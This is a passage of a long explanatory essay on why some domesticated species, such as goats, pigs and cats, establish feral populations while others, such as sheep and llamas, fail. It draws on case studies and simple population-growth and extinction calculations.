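# Why some domesticated species establish feral populations and others fail

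## What it means for a domesticated species to go feral

A feral animal is a free-living descendant of domesticated stock. Pigs, goats, cats and donkeys have formed feral populations over much of the world, and some crops have done so as weeds, but other domesticated species almost never do. Goats, for example, go feral readily and sheep seldom do, although both are grazing herd animals that farmers have carried around the world. People domesticated both about 10,000 years ago, according to dates compiled in *Getting Back to Nature* (Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues, 2019), a review of how domesticated species return to free life.

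The contrast between goats and sheep is clearest in Australia. Feral goats have lived there since early European settlement, and Agriculture Victoria's *Goat (feral or wild)* reports them on 35% of the country and on many offshore islands. The Queensland Government's *Feral goat* page gives an undated total of about 2.3 million. Australian farmers kept about 100 million sheep when *Domestic Sheep (Ovis aries) risk assessment for Australia* (Page, Kirkpatrick and Massam, 2009) was written. Sheep sometimes escape from stations, but few survive long, and the assessment describes feral sheep on the mainland as "almost unknown".

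More than 80% of those sheep were pure Merinos, which breeders developed for fine wool, but Merinos have gone feral elsewhere. Page and colleagues list feral Merinos on Mauna Kea in Hawaii, on islands off New Zealand and on Santa Cruz Island off California. On Santa Cruz, Van Vuren (1992) reports in *Eradication of Feral Goats and Sheep from Island Ecosystems*, about 21,000 sheep were living on 22,000 hectares before hunters began to remove them in 1981. An explanation of why sheep rarely go feral therefore has to account for the same breed failing in one place and multiplying in another.

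### Domesticated, tame, feral, wild

Domestication is genetic change in a population that people breed over generations. Taming changes only an individual. A hand-reared deer may follow its keeper, but its fawns will be born as wary as any others. Conversely, a cat that grew up without people and flees from them is still domesticated, because its ancestry has not changed.

In *What do we owe feral animals?*, Gamborg, Palmer and colleagues (2026) distinguish between whether a population has adapted genetically to life with people and whether people now look after it. Farmed sheep meet both conditions, wolves meet neither, and caged tigers meet only the second. Feral animals meet only the first, since they descend from domesticated animals but live without human care.

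A feral population descends mainly from domesticated ancestors, and people no longer breed it deliberately. The word "mainly" matters because, as Gering and colleagues point out, many wild populations, including wolves, coyotes and wild boar, carry a small share of domestic genes, often around 5 to 10%. A boar with one farm pig among its distant ancestors still counts as wild.

An introduced species is one that people have moved outside its native range, whether its ancestors were wild or domesticated. Australians often call cane toads and red foxes feral, as Gamborg and colleagues note, although both are wild animals that people brought to the continent. An animal can also become feral without being introduced. *Going Wild in the City* (Göttert and Perry, 2023) describes wild yak bulls that enter domestic herds and leave with some of the cows, which then live feral within their ancestors'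 native range.

A commensal population lives off the food, shelter or other by-products of human settlement. Some commensals, such as tropical house geckos, were never domesticated. Street dogs and city pigeons are both commensal and feral, so a feral population may still depend on people. Gering and colleagues accept cats and horses as feral even if people sometimes feed them, because nobody keeps them for a purpose any longer.

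A population is self-sustaining when its births replace its deaths without new escapees or human supplies. That is hard to check where animals keep escaping from farms, because newcomers can make a shrinking group look stable. The horses of Sable Island, a sandbar 36 kilometres long off Nova Scotia, are an unusually clear case. Settlers put about 60 there in 1760, and more arrived in the early nineteenth century. Since 1961 Canadian law has forbidden anyone to feed, treat, remove or add horses. About 12% die in an average winter, and the rate was more than double that in the winter of 2023. Gamborg and colleagues give a peak of close to 600 horses in 2022 and an estimate of 420 in 2024. A population can fluctuate this much and still be self-sustaining if it recovers unaided.

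Feral populations can also have mixed ancestry, which affects what we can learn from them about domesticates. An endoferal population descends from a single domesticated lineage, such as one breed or one crop. An exoferal population comes from a cross, either between domesticated lineages or between a domesticate and a wild relative. Rabbits in Australia are endoferal. The chickens on the Hawaiian island of Kauai are exoferal. Polynesians brought red junglefowl, the chicken's wild ancestor, into the Pacific, and centuries later the descendants of those birds crossed with chickens that Europeans had brought. Because the Kauai birds inherited junglefowl genes, they are weaker evidence than a purely domestic population would be that farm chickens can go feral on their own. Gering and colleagues report that the two origins are about equally common among 23 crops that became weeds or invaders,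 but nobody has made a systematic count for animals.

### From escape to spread

Göttert and Perry adopt a path with three stages: an animal in careful keeping, a free-roaming animal whose owner neglects it, and a feral population without human inputs. These stages describe the loosening tie to people but not whether a population lasts. Animals have to get out, survive, find mates and raise young, and the population is established once births keep up with deaths year after year. Spread, the growth of the range, comes later. A species can fail at any of these steps, and the sheep records that Page and colleagues assembled include failures at nearly every step.

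The sheep that Captain Cook gave to the people of Tahiti died before they could establish a population. On Tristan da Cunha, in the South Atlantic, the islanders left 740 sheep behind when they fled a volcanic eruption in 1961. When they returned in 1963, dogs that had also stayed on the island had killed most of the flock.

Others survived but could not breed. In New Zealand, farmed sheep occasionally stray into country where nobody can muster them. These strays are generally all ewes or wethers (castrated males), so they leave no lambs. This kind of failure results from how farmers manage their flocks, so it is not evidence about whether sheep can live wild. It probably explains some of the absence of feral sheep in other countries where farmers castrate most male lambs.

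A released population can breed and still fail to establish itself. Four Soay sheep, a small, primitive breed, were taken to St Margaret's Island off Wales in 1932. By 1959 there were between 20 and 30, but lightning killed them all late that year. Larger releases have declined more slowly. Over 300 sheep were released in the Kimberley, in the far north of Western Australia, in the late 1920s, and some 40 years later only a small remnant flock of their descendants was left. On Auckland Island, south of New Zealand, people introduced sheep in the 1840s, the 1850s, the 1890s and the early 1900s, but no flock lasted. These repeated failures are harder to attribute to bad luck than a single one would be, and they suggest that something about the island was unsuitable for sheep.

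Feral goats and sheep in Australia differ most in how far they have spread. The first feral goats lived close to the settlements, and goats then spread outward across a third of the continent. In New Zealand, by contrast, feral sheep have declined from widespread flocks on both main islands in the nineteenth century to only eight there, all in remote areas, with four more on smaller islands, by Page and colleagues' count.

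### A first sorting of species

The table gives a rough verdict for each of fourteen domesticates and the place with the best evidence for it. Several of these places are in Hawaii or Australia, where people released many kinds of livestock onto land without native hoofed animals. *Invasive ungulate policy and conservation in Hawaii* (Ikagawa, 2013) reports cattle, goats, sheep and pigs living free in Hawaii more than 200 years after their introduction.

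| Domesticate | First verdict | Place that best shows it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | Widely feral | South America, since 1493 | Göttert and Perry |
| Goat | Widely feral | Australia, on 35% of the country | Agriculture Victoria |
| Cat | Widely feral | Sardinia, for about 3,000 years | Göttert and Perry |
| Horse | Widely feral | Sable Island, Canada, since 1760 | Gamborg and colleagues |
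| Donkey | Widely feral | Kimberley, Australia, since the 1930s | Göttert and Perry |
| Rabbit | Widely feral | Australia, from repeated introductions | Gering and colleagues |
| Dromedary camel | Feral only in some places | Australia, since about 1910 | Göttert and Perry |
| Water buffalo | Feral only in some places | Western Australia, since the 1850s | Göttert and Perry |
| Cattle | Feral only in some places | Hawaii, for over 200 years | Ikagawa |
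| Sheep | Feral only in some places, mostly islands | Santa Cruz Island, California | Van Vuren |
| Chicken | Feral only in some places | Kauai, Hawaii, mixed with junglefowl | Gering and colleagues |
| Turkey | Feral only in some places | Hawke's Bay, New Zealand, since the 1860s | Göttert and Perry |
| Llama | Rarely or never | Australia, where an introduction in 1900 failed | Göttert and Perry |
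| Guinea pig | Rarely or never | No feral population known anywhere | Göttert and Perry |

Time since domestication does not separate the species that establish feral populations from those that fail. Gering and colleagues date the domestication of both pigs and cattle to about 10,300 years ago, and that of horses and donkeys to 5,500 years ago, later than sheep and earlier than chickens.

The verdicts at the top of the table are more certain than those at the bottom. Feral populations damage vegetation and appear in government pest notices, while a few llamas that died in the bush leave little trace. The verdict on llamas is based on one attempt. Guinea pigs have had far more chances to go feral because people keep them as pets all over the world, so the lack of feral populations is stronger evidence of failure. Reported successes also need checking. Gering and colleagues include the silkworm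 among domesticates that have gone feral but don't describe any feral population of it.

Whether a species seems able to go feral depends partly on where it was released. Settlers put horses, hogs and goats ashore on Sable Island in 1760, and only the horses survived.

### Cases that strain the definition

Feral animals can be domesticated again, as longhorn cattle were. Europeans brought cattle to the Americas, where they went feral, and ranchers later domesticated their descendants. Genetic work that Gering and colleagues cite traces longhorns to a mixture of taurine cattle and zebu, which people had domesticated separately from different populations of the aurochs, the extinct wild ox. This mixture may have helped them adapt to conditions outside their native range. By the definition above, the herds stopped being feral when people resumed breeding them. Their feral past still matters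 when comparing species, because a breed that has lived free for generations is probably better prepared to do so again than one that has never been feral.

Przewalski's horse, the stocky horse of the Central Asian steppe, is harder to classify. Zoologists long treated it as the last truly wild horse. In 2018 Gaunitz and colleagues published ancient DNA in *Science* that led Gering and colleagues to classify it as feral, a descendant of horses that the Botai people of what is now Kazakhstan had domesticated. They add that it has since crossed with ordinary domestic horses, which would make it exoferal. Later work disputes the classification. DNA can establish that Przewalski's horses descend from the horses at Botai sites, but not whether the Botai people bred those horses or only hunted or penned wild ones. If they did not breed them, Przewalski's horses were never domesticated and cannot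 be feral. The answer matters little for comparing species, since horses have gone feral on Sable Island and elsewhere.

Göttert and Perry hold that the wild sheep now living in Europe, which many people take for native fauna, are feral descendants of early domestic sheep. If so, sheep have one very old feral success, though it too began on islands, chiefly Corsica and Sardinia. According to the review *Evolution of the sheep coat*, the European mouflon and the Soay sheep of Scotland both went feral before fleece became a commodity, so neither is much evidence of how a modern wool breed would fare in the wild.

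Researchers disagree about whether a feral population can become wild again. The animal behaviourist Edward Price argued that Japanese quail in Hawaii could count as wild because they had been feral for many generations and no longer showed domestic behaviour. Göttert and Perry reject this because the birds probably passed through a genetic bottleneck in captivity and are newcomers that compete with native species. The bottleneck is a good reason, since it concerns ancestry. The competition shows only that the quail are introduced, because wild birds released in Hawaii would have the same effect.

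Finally, researchers differ on how much breeding amounts to domestication. Gering and colleagues count American mink as domesticated, although by their reckoning fur farmers had bred them for only about 80 years. Göttert and Perry go further and place every organism in the pet and ornamental plant trades somewhere on the path to domestication. The broader the definition, the easier going feral will look, because an animal that captivity has barely changed has little to regain. Mink are therefore poor evidence on the puzzle of sheep and goats, which people have bred for thousands of years.

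### Three old beliefs

Gering and colleagues identify three long-held beliefs that have slowed research on feral populations, and find only mixed support for each. One is that domestic stock cannot adapt quickly because it is genetically uniform or has only recently arrived. That may be true of a small inbred group, but it poorly describes populations that arise from crosses, as the longhorn's ancestors did.

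Captive breeding often, but not always, lowers an animal's fitness, meaning its success in surviving and reproducing, once it lives outside captivity. Crosses between farmed and wild fish often do worse than wild fish. But gene variants from domestic pigs may raise the fertility of wild boar populations near farms, so traits that farmers selected can also be an advantage in the wild. A handicap shared by all domestic animals would not explain why goats and sheep, which have been in captivity equally long, differ in how readily they establish feral populations.

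One old idea is that feral animals revert to the form of their wild ancestors. Darwin doubted that this always happens. Most feral mammals whose brains researchers have measured still have the smaller brains of domestic animals, yet their populations persist.

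## Animals that live off people and animals that live without them

Some feral populations last for generations only because people are nearby. The animals may eat refuse or nest in buildings, or they may breed too slowly to replace their dead and depend on strays and abandoned pets to maintain their numbers. Counting these populations as successes overstates how well their species can live without human care.

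Population size alone is a poor guide to whether animals can live without people, because animals that people feed can be extremely abundant. Researchers have better evidence if they know whether births replace deaths without counting newcomers, what happens when people cut off the animals' food or another supply, or what happens when the people leave.

### Feral dogs in central Italy

The feral dogs of the Abruzzo, a mountainous region east of Rome, appear fully independent of people. In *The ecology and behaviour of feral dogs*, Boitani, Francisci and Ciucci (2016) describe one group in the Apennines that they chose as an example of truly feral life. Nobody deliberately gave these dogs food or shelter, and the dogs avoided people and showed no sign of having been socialised to them.

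Boitani and Ciucci (1995) concluded in *Comparative Social Ecology of Feral Dogs and Wolves* that feral dogs do not reproduce fast enough to sustain themselves. They drew on a three-year project in the Abruzzo and on earlier work elsewhere. Many of the young die, and the groups depend indirectly on people for food and new members. A group can therefore keep its numbers steady for years even though it would shrink each year if no other dogs joined it.

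How dogs raise their pups may be part of the explanation. Wolves rely on their pack to hunt and to help rear the young. Dogs mostly forage alone on human refuse and give little help with one another's pups (Marshall-Pescini, Cafazzo and colleagues, 2017, *Integrating social ecology in explanations of wolf–dog behavioral differences*), so a feral mother probably has to feed herself and her litter with little help. Boitani and Ciucci hypothesise that much of feral dogs' social behaviour is left over from artificial selection and does little to help them survive in the wild. They call for studies in other habitats and over many generations.

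Dogs can feed themselves for a while where prey is easy to catch. When the islanders left Tristan da Cunha for two years, the dogs there killed and ate the abandoned sheep. But people had brought those sheep to the island, and two years was too short to show whether the dogs could have kept up their numbers by breeding.

### City pigeons with less food

Feral pigeons descend from domesticated rock doves. The Swiss city of Basel had about 20,000 of them, according to Animal Aid's *The case for the humane control of pigeons*. The Swiss campaign site Wild beim Wild (2026) reports that shooting and trapping killed 100,014 of the city's pigeons between 1961 and 1985 without any lasting decline. That is about 4,000 birds a year, or a fifth of the population. According to Wild beim Wild, each cull freed food and nesting sites, which immigrants and extra young then took up.

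In 1988 the group Pigeon Action began a public campaign in Basel against feeding pigeons and set up lofts from which it removed eggs. Animal Aid reports that the population halved within four years. Both organisations oppose culling, so they have reason to favour this account. Because the campaign reduced both food and eggs, the figures can't show how much of the decline came from less food alone.

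*Reducing the availability of food to control feral pigeons* describes a one-year experiment in Barcelona that used public education to discourage feeding in two districts and compared them with a control district. In the two districts, people put out significantly less food and pigeon density fell by 40%, while the researchers detected no change in the control district. In the district they analysed most closely, the decline was due mainly to the loss of food, not to culling. The pigeons caught at the end were larger than those caught at the start but in poorer condition, perhaps because smaller birds had died or moved away first.

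Basel's pigeons withstood the culling of a fifth of their number every year, but people kept feeding them. Culling leaves the food in place for replacement birds, whereas reducing the food lowers the number of birds a city can support. A population's ability to withstand culling is therefore poor evidence that it can live without people.

In another article, *Pigeons Switzerland*, the site Wild beim Wild objects to feeding bans, arguing that city pigeons keep breeding when food is short. It attributes this to a genetically fixed reproductive drive, so that a ban works by starving birds. If this is right, it matters a great deal for the pigeons' welfare, but it does not make them any less dependent on food from people. Zurich's experience doesn't settle the question, because organised groups still feed pigeons there despite the canton's ban, which has applied to pigeons since January 2023.

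Neither Basel nor Barcelona lost all its pigeons, so some of the birds must have had other food. Rose, Nagel and Haag-Wackernagel (2006), in *Spatio-temporal use of the urban habitat by feral pigeons (Columba livia)*, note that feral pigeons have partly kept their ancestors' habit of flying to farmland to feed. Earlier studies reported maximum distances ranging from under 0.5 kilometres to at least 18 kilometres. Pigeons that eat spilt grain in fields can live without being fed in the street, but they still depend on farming.

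### The house mice of St Kilda

The last 36 residents of St Kilda, a group of Scottish islands 41 miles west of North Uist, were evacuated at their own request in 1930. House mice had come to the islands with people and evolved there into a larger form than the mainland mouse. They were commensal, though never domesticated, and they died out after the islanders left.

The mice lasted less than a decade, but accounts conflict on how quickly they disappeared. Recently Extinct Species' *Mus musculus muralis Barrett-Hamilton, 1899* gives the last record as August 1931, whereas a museum note from the University of St Andrews reports that they survived for eight years. Both may be right, because a last record is only the last time someone reported a mouse, and by then nobody lived on the islands to notice later ones.

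The museum note attributes the extinction to the mice's reliance on human habitation for food. That is plausible, but the Fair Isle Bird Observatory cautions that nobody knows the precise reasons. Field mice also lived on St Kilda, and they may have moved into the house mice's habitat and competed with them. If so, the house mice had benefited from people partly because human presence kept the field mice away.

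House mice can live away from houses. On Montague Island, off Australia, they spread through several habitats, and managers had to lay poison bait to get rid of them. So the St Kilda mice probably died out because of conditions on those islands, not because the species cannot live without people. Human breeding cannot have been the cause either, since the mice had never been domesticated. Domestication is therefore not necessarily the cause when a domestic animal dies out after people leave. The Soay sheep of St Kilda, which are domesticated, still live on the islands.

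### Where Europe's unmanaged honey bees come from

Newcomers are a much larger problem with honey bees in European woods, because swarms escape from hives every spring. An unmanaged colony reproduces by splitting, when the old queen leaves with some of the workers to found a new nest, often in a hollow tree, and a young queen takes over the old one. Researchers therefore count colonies rather than individual bees.

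It is doubtful whether honey bees are domesticated. Queens mate in flight, usually beyond the beekeeper's control, and no genetic marker reliably separates hive bees from wild ones, according to a preprint by Kohl and Rutschmann, *The wild honeybee population of Europe is in decline*. The bees are better evidence of how newcomers can hide a population's decline than of how domestication changes an animal.

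In *Population demography of feral honeybee colonies in central European forests*, Kohl, Rutschmann and Steffan-Dewenter (2022) surveyed managed forests in southern Germany using maps of trees with black woodpecker holes, which are probably the main nest sites for bees there. They checked the trees in July after the swarming season, in September, and in April before the next swarms emerged. Because a new swarm can quickly fill the nest of a colony that has died, the researchers tested whether the same colonies had survived by comparing the DNA of bees from nine nests that were active both before and after swarming. In eight of them, the queens were close relatives.

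Across 112 colonies, 90% survived the summer, 16% the winter and about 72% the spring, which comes to 10.6% over a full year. Kohl and colleagues then calculated how the population would change without swarms from hives:

annual growth rate = s + (s × n)

Here s is the share of colonies that survive the year and n is the number of swarms each survivor produces. With n set at 2, based on published studies, the growth rate is 0.32, and only about 1% of the colonies would remain after four years. For the population to hold steady, each surviving colony would have to produce more than eight swarms a year.

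Yet the forests have about as many bee colonies every summer. In the Swabian Alb, colonies occupied between 12% and 14.5% of the trees each July from 2018 to 2020. In the counties of Coburg and Lichtenfels, researchers found no living colonies in April 2020, but by July bees were nesting in almost 10% of the trees. Kohl and colleagues estimate that about 70% of the forest colonies each year are recent immigrants, most likely from beekeepers' hives. A census taken only in July would have made the population look stable.

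Swarms also prefer holes that bees have used before. After a winter in which every colony in a Swabian sample had died, new swarms moved into 64% of the trees that had held bees the previous summer but only 14% of the others. People who see bees in the same oak year after year may therefore be seeing a series of short-lived colonies rather than one lasting colony.

Rutschmann, Remter and Roth (2025) found in *Monitoring Free‐Living Honeybee Colonies in Germany* that volunteers' reports can overstate how many colonies survive. About 12% of the colonies the researchers monitored in Munich survived each year, against 29% of those that volunteers reported from around the country. Volunteers tended to stop reporting once a nest showed no activity. They sent no report the following year for 59% of their occupied nests, while the researchers lacked a follow-up for only 3% of theirs. When the researchers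 assumed that the missing colonies had died, the survival rate in the volunteers' data dropped to about 13%.

Germany is an extreme case. The table lists survival rates that Kohl and Rutschmann gathered from nine studies covering 700 nest sites in seven countries. The last two columns use the formula above to give the growth rate if each colony produces two swarms a year, and the number of swarms each colony would need to produce for the population to hold steady.

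| Place | Nest sites | Colonies surviving a year | Annual growth rate at two swarms | Swarms needed to hold steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southeast England | 63 | 37.0% | 1.11 | 1.7 |
| Saintonge, France | 140 | 31.8% | 0.95 | 2.1 |
| Luxembourg | 73 | 31.6% | 0.95 | 2.2 |
| Northeastern Poland | 67 | 30.7% | 0.92 | 2.3 |
| Galicia, Spain | 37 | 28.6% | 0.86 | 2.5 |
| Munich | 107 | 13.3% | 0.40 | 6.5 |
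| Dortmund | 30 | 12.1% | 0.36 | 7.3 |
| Southern German forests | 77 | 10.6% | 0.32 | 8.4 |
| Switzerland, north of the Alps | 106 | 9.6% | 0.29 | 9.4 |

The assumption of two swarms hardly affects the result for Germany and Switzerland, because no plausible number would be enough to sustain the populations there. It matters a great deal for France, Luxembourg, Poland and Spain, where an average of two and a half swarms would make all four populations stable or growing. An average of one and a half would put even England's population into decline. Swarms are difficult to count in the field, and the figure of two comes from unmanaged colonies in hives of limited size, so it is still unsettled whether these populations sustain themselves.

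The most hopeful result for the bees comes from six English landed estates with many old trees, where researchers found 2.5 wild colonies per square kilometre, roughly ten times the density in the German forests. In *Wild honey bees on English landed estates*, a summary for beekeepers, Colyer and Verrier give a survival rate of about 41%, higher than the 37% in Kohl and Rutschmann's table. At 41%, 1.4 swarms per colony a year would be enough to keep the population stable. Colyer and Verrier caution that the sample is small and that nobody compared swarming rates among local colonies. Kohl and Rutschmann project that the English population would more than quadruple in ten years without immigrants, but at the 37% survival in their table it would slightly less than triple.

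Another preprint, Kolasa, Molasy and Oleksa's *(R)evolution Stings Back*, argues that free-living colonies can form self-sustaining populations despite high mortality. Andrzej Oleksa, one of its authors, also supplied data on the Polish colonies in the table. The general point is correct, because a population that loses six colonies out of ten each year will still grow if each survivor swarms twice. But this does not show that the German population can sustain itself, because nine out of ten of its colonies die.

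Some of the disagreement is about what "wild" means. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the Red List of threatened species, does not regard a population as wild if it would go extinct within ten years without intensive management, such as regular restocking from captivity. Kohl and Rutschmann estimate that free-living honey bees in Europe decline by a median of 56% over a decade, and on that basis class them as both wild and endangered. But a population shrinking at that rate is not self-sustaining. In October 2025 a team led by Honey Bee Watch announced that wild honey bees in the European Union had moved from "Data Deficient" to "Endangered" (*Wild Honey Bees Receive New IUCN Red List Status*, 2025). For Europe as a whole the status is still "Data Deficient", according to *Red Listed*, an article from BIBBA, a British association of bee breeders.

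Low survival rates also don't prove that the bees would die out if people left. The calculation excludes escaped swarms but not the effects of the hives they came from. Southern Germany has about four managed colonies per square kilometre. These may compete with the forest bees for flowers, and that competition would end if beekeeping did. But the forests seem to be poor habitat. The main trees, beech and spruce, are wind-pollinated and offer bees little food, and woodpecker holes may be too small to hold enough honey for the winter.

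Elsewhere European honey bees have done much better. Kohl and colleagues compare the German colonies with feral ones in the Arnot Forest in the northeastern United States and in Wyperfield National Park in southeastern Australia. Annual survival there is 79% and 76% for established colonies, but only 24% and 32% for new ones. Kohl and colleagues average the rates for new and established colonies to get growth rates of 1.55 and 1.62. These are too high, because if each surviving colony produces two swarms, there are twice as many new colonies as old ones. Weighting the survival rates accordingly gives growth rates of about 1.27 and 1.40, still well above 1.

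In both places feral colonies outnumber managed ones, so natural selection can act on them without a constant inflow of hive bees. Some feral bees in the northeastern United States differ genetically from their managed neighbours, probably in ways that help them live with *Varroa destructor*, a parasitic mite that has killed many colonies. Most of the German forest bees left a hive too recently to have adapted in this way, and the swarms that keep up their numbers may also be preventing them from adapting.

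Even frequent escapes may not produce a lasting feral population. Asia has about 45 million managed honey bee colonies, most of them probably of European descent, and swarms must often escape. These bees seem unable to form self-sustaining populations there, though *Density of wild honey bee, Apis mellifera, colonies worldwide* notes that this still needs to be confirmed. In Sweden, researchers are only now finding out whether wild colonies exist. The Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences (SLU, 2026) has asked the public to report them and planned to revisit some in spring 2026 to see which had survived.

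### Degrees of dependence

An animal can depend on people for some things and not others. The Abruzzo dogs find their own shelter but need human food and new dogs to join them. City pigeons breed quickly enough to replace heavy losses but must live near people or their crops to eat. Goats in dry parts of Australia find their own food but often drink water that graziers provide for livestock. The term "feral" accurately describes all of these animals but does little to distinguish those that would last without people from those that wouldn't.

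Cats vary in how much they depend on people. In a fed colony, a caretaker may put out food every day and abandoned pets may join, so even a large colony is not evidence that cats can live without people. But cats have also lived and hunted seabirds on Marion Island in the Southern Ocean, where the only people were at a research station. We should judge whether a species can go feral by populations like this one, and fed colonies elsewhere are not evidence that it cannot.

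Kolasa and colleagues define a domestic population as one that cannot sustain itself outside environments that people have modified. By that definition, any population that established itself in the wild would not have been domestic, so nobody could ask why some domesticated species succeed there. Defining domestication by genetic change and measuring dependence on people separately avoids this problem.

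Dependence on people also becomes apparent sooner in some populations than in others. Without new swarms, the German forest bees would almost vanish within four years. A population with a growth rate of 0.95, like the one in Saintonge, would take about 14 years to halve, and a few years of counts could easily miss that decline because numbers also vary between good and bad seasons. The sheep released in the Kimberley dwindled so slowly that a visitor in the 1930s could have taken them for an established population.

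## Founders, breeding rate and survival

A sum like the one for honey bee colonies also gives the growth rate of a mammal population. It counts only females, because one male can father many young and the number of females therefore limits the number of births:

annual growth rate = adult survival + (female young per female × their survival to breeding age)

A population grows if the share of adult females still alive a year later, plus the number of daughters each female adds to the breeding population that year, is more than 1. For simplicity, this formula assumes that females breed at one year old.

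The figures in this table are invented, to show how the sum works.

| Invented case | Adult survival | Daughters per female per year | Share of daughters that reach breeding age | Annual growth rate | Adult survival needed to hold steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.50 | 4 | 0.20 | 1.30 | 0.20 |
| Donkeys | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 1.17 | 0.76 |
| Sheep among predators | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

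A sow's pregnancy lasts less than four months, so she can have two litters in a year. The hypothetical pig herd grows by 30% a year even though half the sows and four in five piglets die. A donkey's pregnancy lasts about a year, so a female can have at most one foal a year. She has less than a tenth as many daughters as the sow, but the donkey herd still grows by 17% because adults rarely die.

Ewes have more daughters than jennies, but the flock shrinks by 12% a year. If the predators disappeared and survival rose to 0.9 for adults and 0.6 for lambs, the flock would grow by 26% a year at the same birth rate. Slow breeders whose adults live long can therefore establish feral populations, while faster breeders with low adult survival can fail. However, slow breeders can withstand fewer losses. The pig population would hold steady if only one sow in five survived the year, whereas the donkey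 population would decline if it lost more than about a quarter of its adults.

Real donkeys do not breed at one year old. If the hypothetical jennies had their first foal at three, their herd would grow by about 12% a year instead of 17%. Later breeding slows growth but cannot by itself cause decline, because a female who exactly replaces herself does so whether her daughters breed early or late. This assumes that the second term already accounts for deaths up to the true breeding age.

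### Five cats on Marion Island

Marion Island offers real figures for a similar calculation. Five domestic cats arrived there as pets in 1949, according to Bloomer (1991), in *The effects of artificial control on the feral cat Felis catus*, and by 1975 their feral descendants numbered an estimated 2,139, with a standard error of 290. The average growth rate over those 26 years was

(2,139 ÷ 5)^(1/26) = 1.26

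or 26% a year. Bester (2002) gives the same rate, but Bester and Skinner (1978), in *The Marion Island cat programme*, give 23%. Both figures describe the same growth. A population that grows continuously at 23.3% a year is 26% larger after twelve months, because kittens born early in the year have kittens of their own, much as interest added daily comes to more than the quoted rate. van Aarde (1980), in *The diet and feeding behaviour of feral cats*, uses the 23.3% rate to work back from 2,137 cats in 1975 to 1,693 a year earlier, which is a rise of 26%.

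The published rate matches the growth from five cats to 2,139 so exactly that it was probably calculated from those two numbers rather than from repeated counts. The estimate of about 3,400 cats for 1977, which several accounts of the island repeat, is probably also a projection, since it equals 2,139 plus two more years of growth at that rate. The only figure between the five cats and the 2,139 is van Aarde's, of roughly 200 cats in 1965/66, which is close to the 208 or so that steady growth from five cats would have produced by 1965.

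Perhaps only four of the five cats bred. IOL's *Marion's slow recovery from feral felines* reports that one was a tortoiseshell male who was apparently sterile, since his coat colour never reappeared. Four founders would have needed to increase by 27% a year, nearly the same rate as five.

The population could grow this fast even if few kittens survived. Van Aarde estimated that an adult female on Marion was pregnant for about 130 days a year, long enough for two litters. Bloomer found that the pregnant cats hunters later shot there carried an average of 4.63 foetuses, so a female could bear four or five daughters a year. If between 60% and 90% of adult females survived each year, only 8% to 14% of those daughters had to reach breeding age to produce a growth rate of 1.26. The assumption that females first breed at one year fits cats well, because they mature at about nine months.

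Cats on Dassen Island, off South Africa, had smaller litters but raised more of their kittens. Apps (1983), in *Aspects of the ecology of feral cats on Dassen Island, South Africa*, found an average litter of 2.7. Of the kittens born between August 1979 and January 1980, 80% were still alive in June 1980. At that survival rate, one litter a year would add about 1.1 young females for each adult female, so the population would grow even if half the adults died. The population grew from 20–25 cats in May 1979 to 37–50 in June 1980, as it recovered from a heavy cull.

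The Marion population later declined. In 1977 researchers infected 96 captive cats with feline panleucopaenia, a viral disease, and released them around the island. By 1982 about 615 cats were left. *Effects of feline panleucopaenia on the population characteristics of feral cats* puts the average decline at 29% a year, a growth rate of 0.71, although this depends on the doubtful starting figure for 1977. Litters became smaller and more cats died at each age, so both terms of the formula fell. The decline slowed to 8% in 1982, and hunters and trappers had to remove the remaining cats. The island has had no cats since 1991, according to Di Giallonardo and Holmes (2015), in *Exploring Host–Pathogen Interactions through Biological Control*.

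### How small groups die out by chance

A growth rate above 1 does not guarantee that a few founders will establish a population. Two founding females may both die before either has a daughter, even if most females in the same conditions would have several. A simple birth-death model gives the probability that a population will establish.

Suppose that each female has the same chance of dying in any month and the same chance of bearing a daughter, whatever happens to the others. Call the death rate d and the birth rate b. The chance that a founder dies before she has a daughter is d/(b + d). If she has a daughter first, there are two females, and both of their family lines must die out for hers to disappear. The chance q that one founder's line dies out therefore satisfies

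q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] × q²

The equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = d/b. When births exceed deaths, the chance is d/b. When they do not, every line is certain to die out eventually. For a population to disappear, every founder's line has to fail, so with N female founders

chance of extinction = (d/b)^N

| Deaths for every birth | 2 founders | 6 founders | 20 founders | 100 founders |
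|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 1.6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 26% | 1.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 74% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 1 or more | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Adding founders greatly improves a population's chance of survival when births comfortably exceed deaths. At 0.8 deaths for every birth, a group of two will probably die out, while a group of 20 will almost certainly survive. If deaths match or exceed births, a group of any size will eventually die out, though a larger one will take longer.

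Real releases are riskier than the model implies because it treats each animal's survival as independent, whereas a drought or a hard winter affects them all at once. Lightning killed every sheep on St Margaret's Island, which would be almost impossible under the model. The founders must also include both sexes. Two animals picked without regard to sex will be the same sex half the time. With six animals, the chance that all are the same sex is about 3%.

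Chance probably explains some of the contrasting outcomes on Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean. Most of the cats people took there in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries left no lasting population, but a few more brought in the 1950s did. Pontier (2005) records two cats from France in 1951, which disappeared from the research station but may have survived elsewhere, and a male and a female in 1956. The population was an estimated 1,750 cats by 1971 and 3,500 by 1977. Pontier gives a mean growth rate of 33% a year, the rate at which two cats in 1951 would become 3,500 in 1977. The estimates imply growth of only about 12% a year between 1971 and 1977, so if they are right, the population must have grown faster before 1971. The feral cattle of Amsterdam Island, also in the southern Indian Ocean, likewise descend from a handful of animals, and the feral banteng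 (a kind of Asian cattle) of northern Australia descend from a single small herd.

### The Allee effect

In a small population, each animal may survive or breed less well than it would in a larger one. Ecologists call this an Allee effect. Scattered animals may fail to find mates, for instance, or a group may have too few members to watch for predators.

A weak Allee effect only slows the growth of a small population. A strong one makes a population shrink if it is below a threshold size. Suppose a flock of sheep would grow by 20% a year, but wild dogs kill ten sheep every year however large the flock is. The threshold is 50 sheep, because 20% of 50 is ten. A flock of 60 grows to 62 in the first year and then faster. A flock of 40 falls to 38, then to about 36, and disappears within nine years.

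In the birth-death model, a small flock has the same birth and death rates per bird as a large one, but is more exposed to chance. Below an Allee threshold, a flock's rates are worse, so it tends to decline even without bad luck. If a species has failed to establish itself after many small releases because of a strong Allee effect, one large release might still succeed.

### Deer, alpacas and other releases in New Zealand

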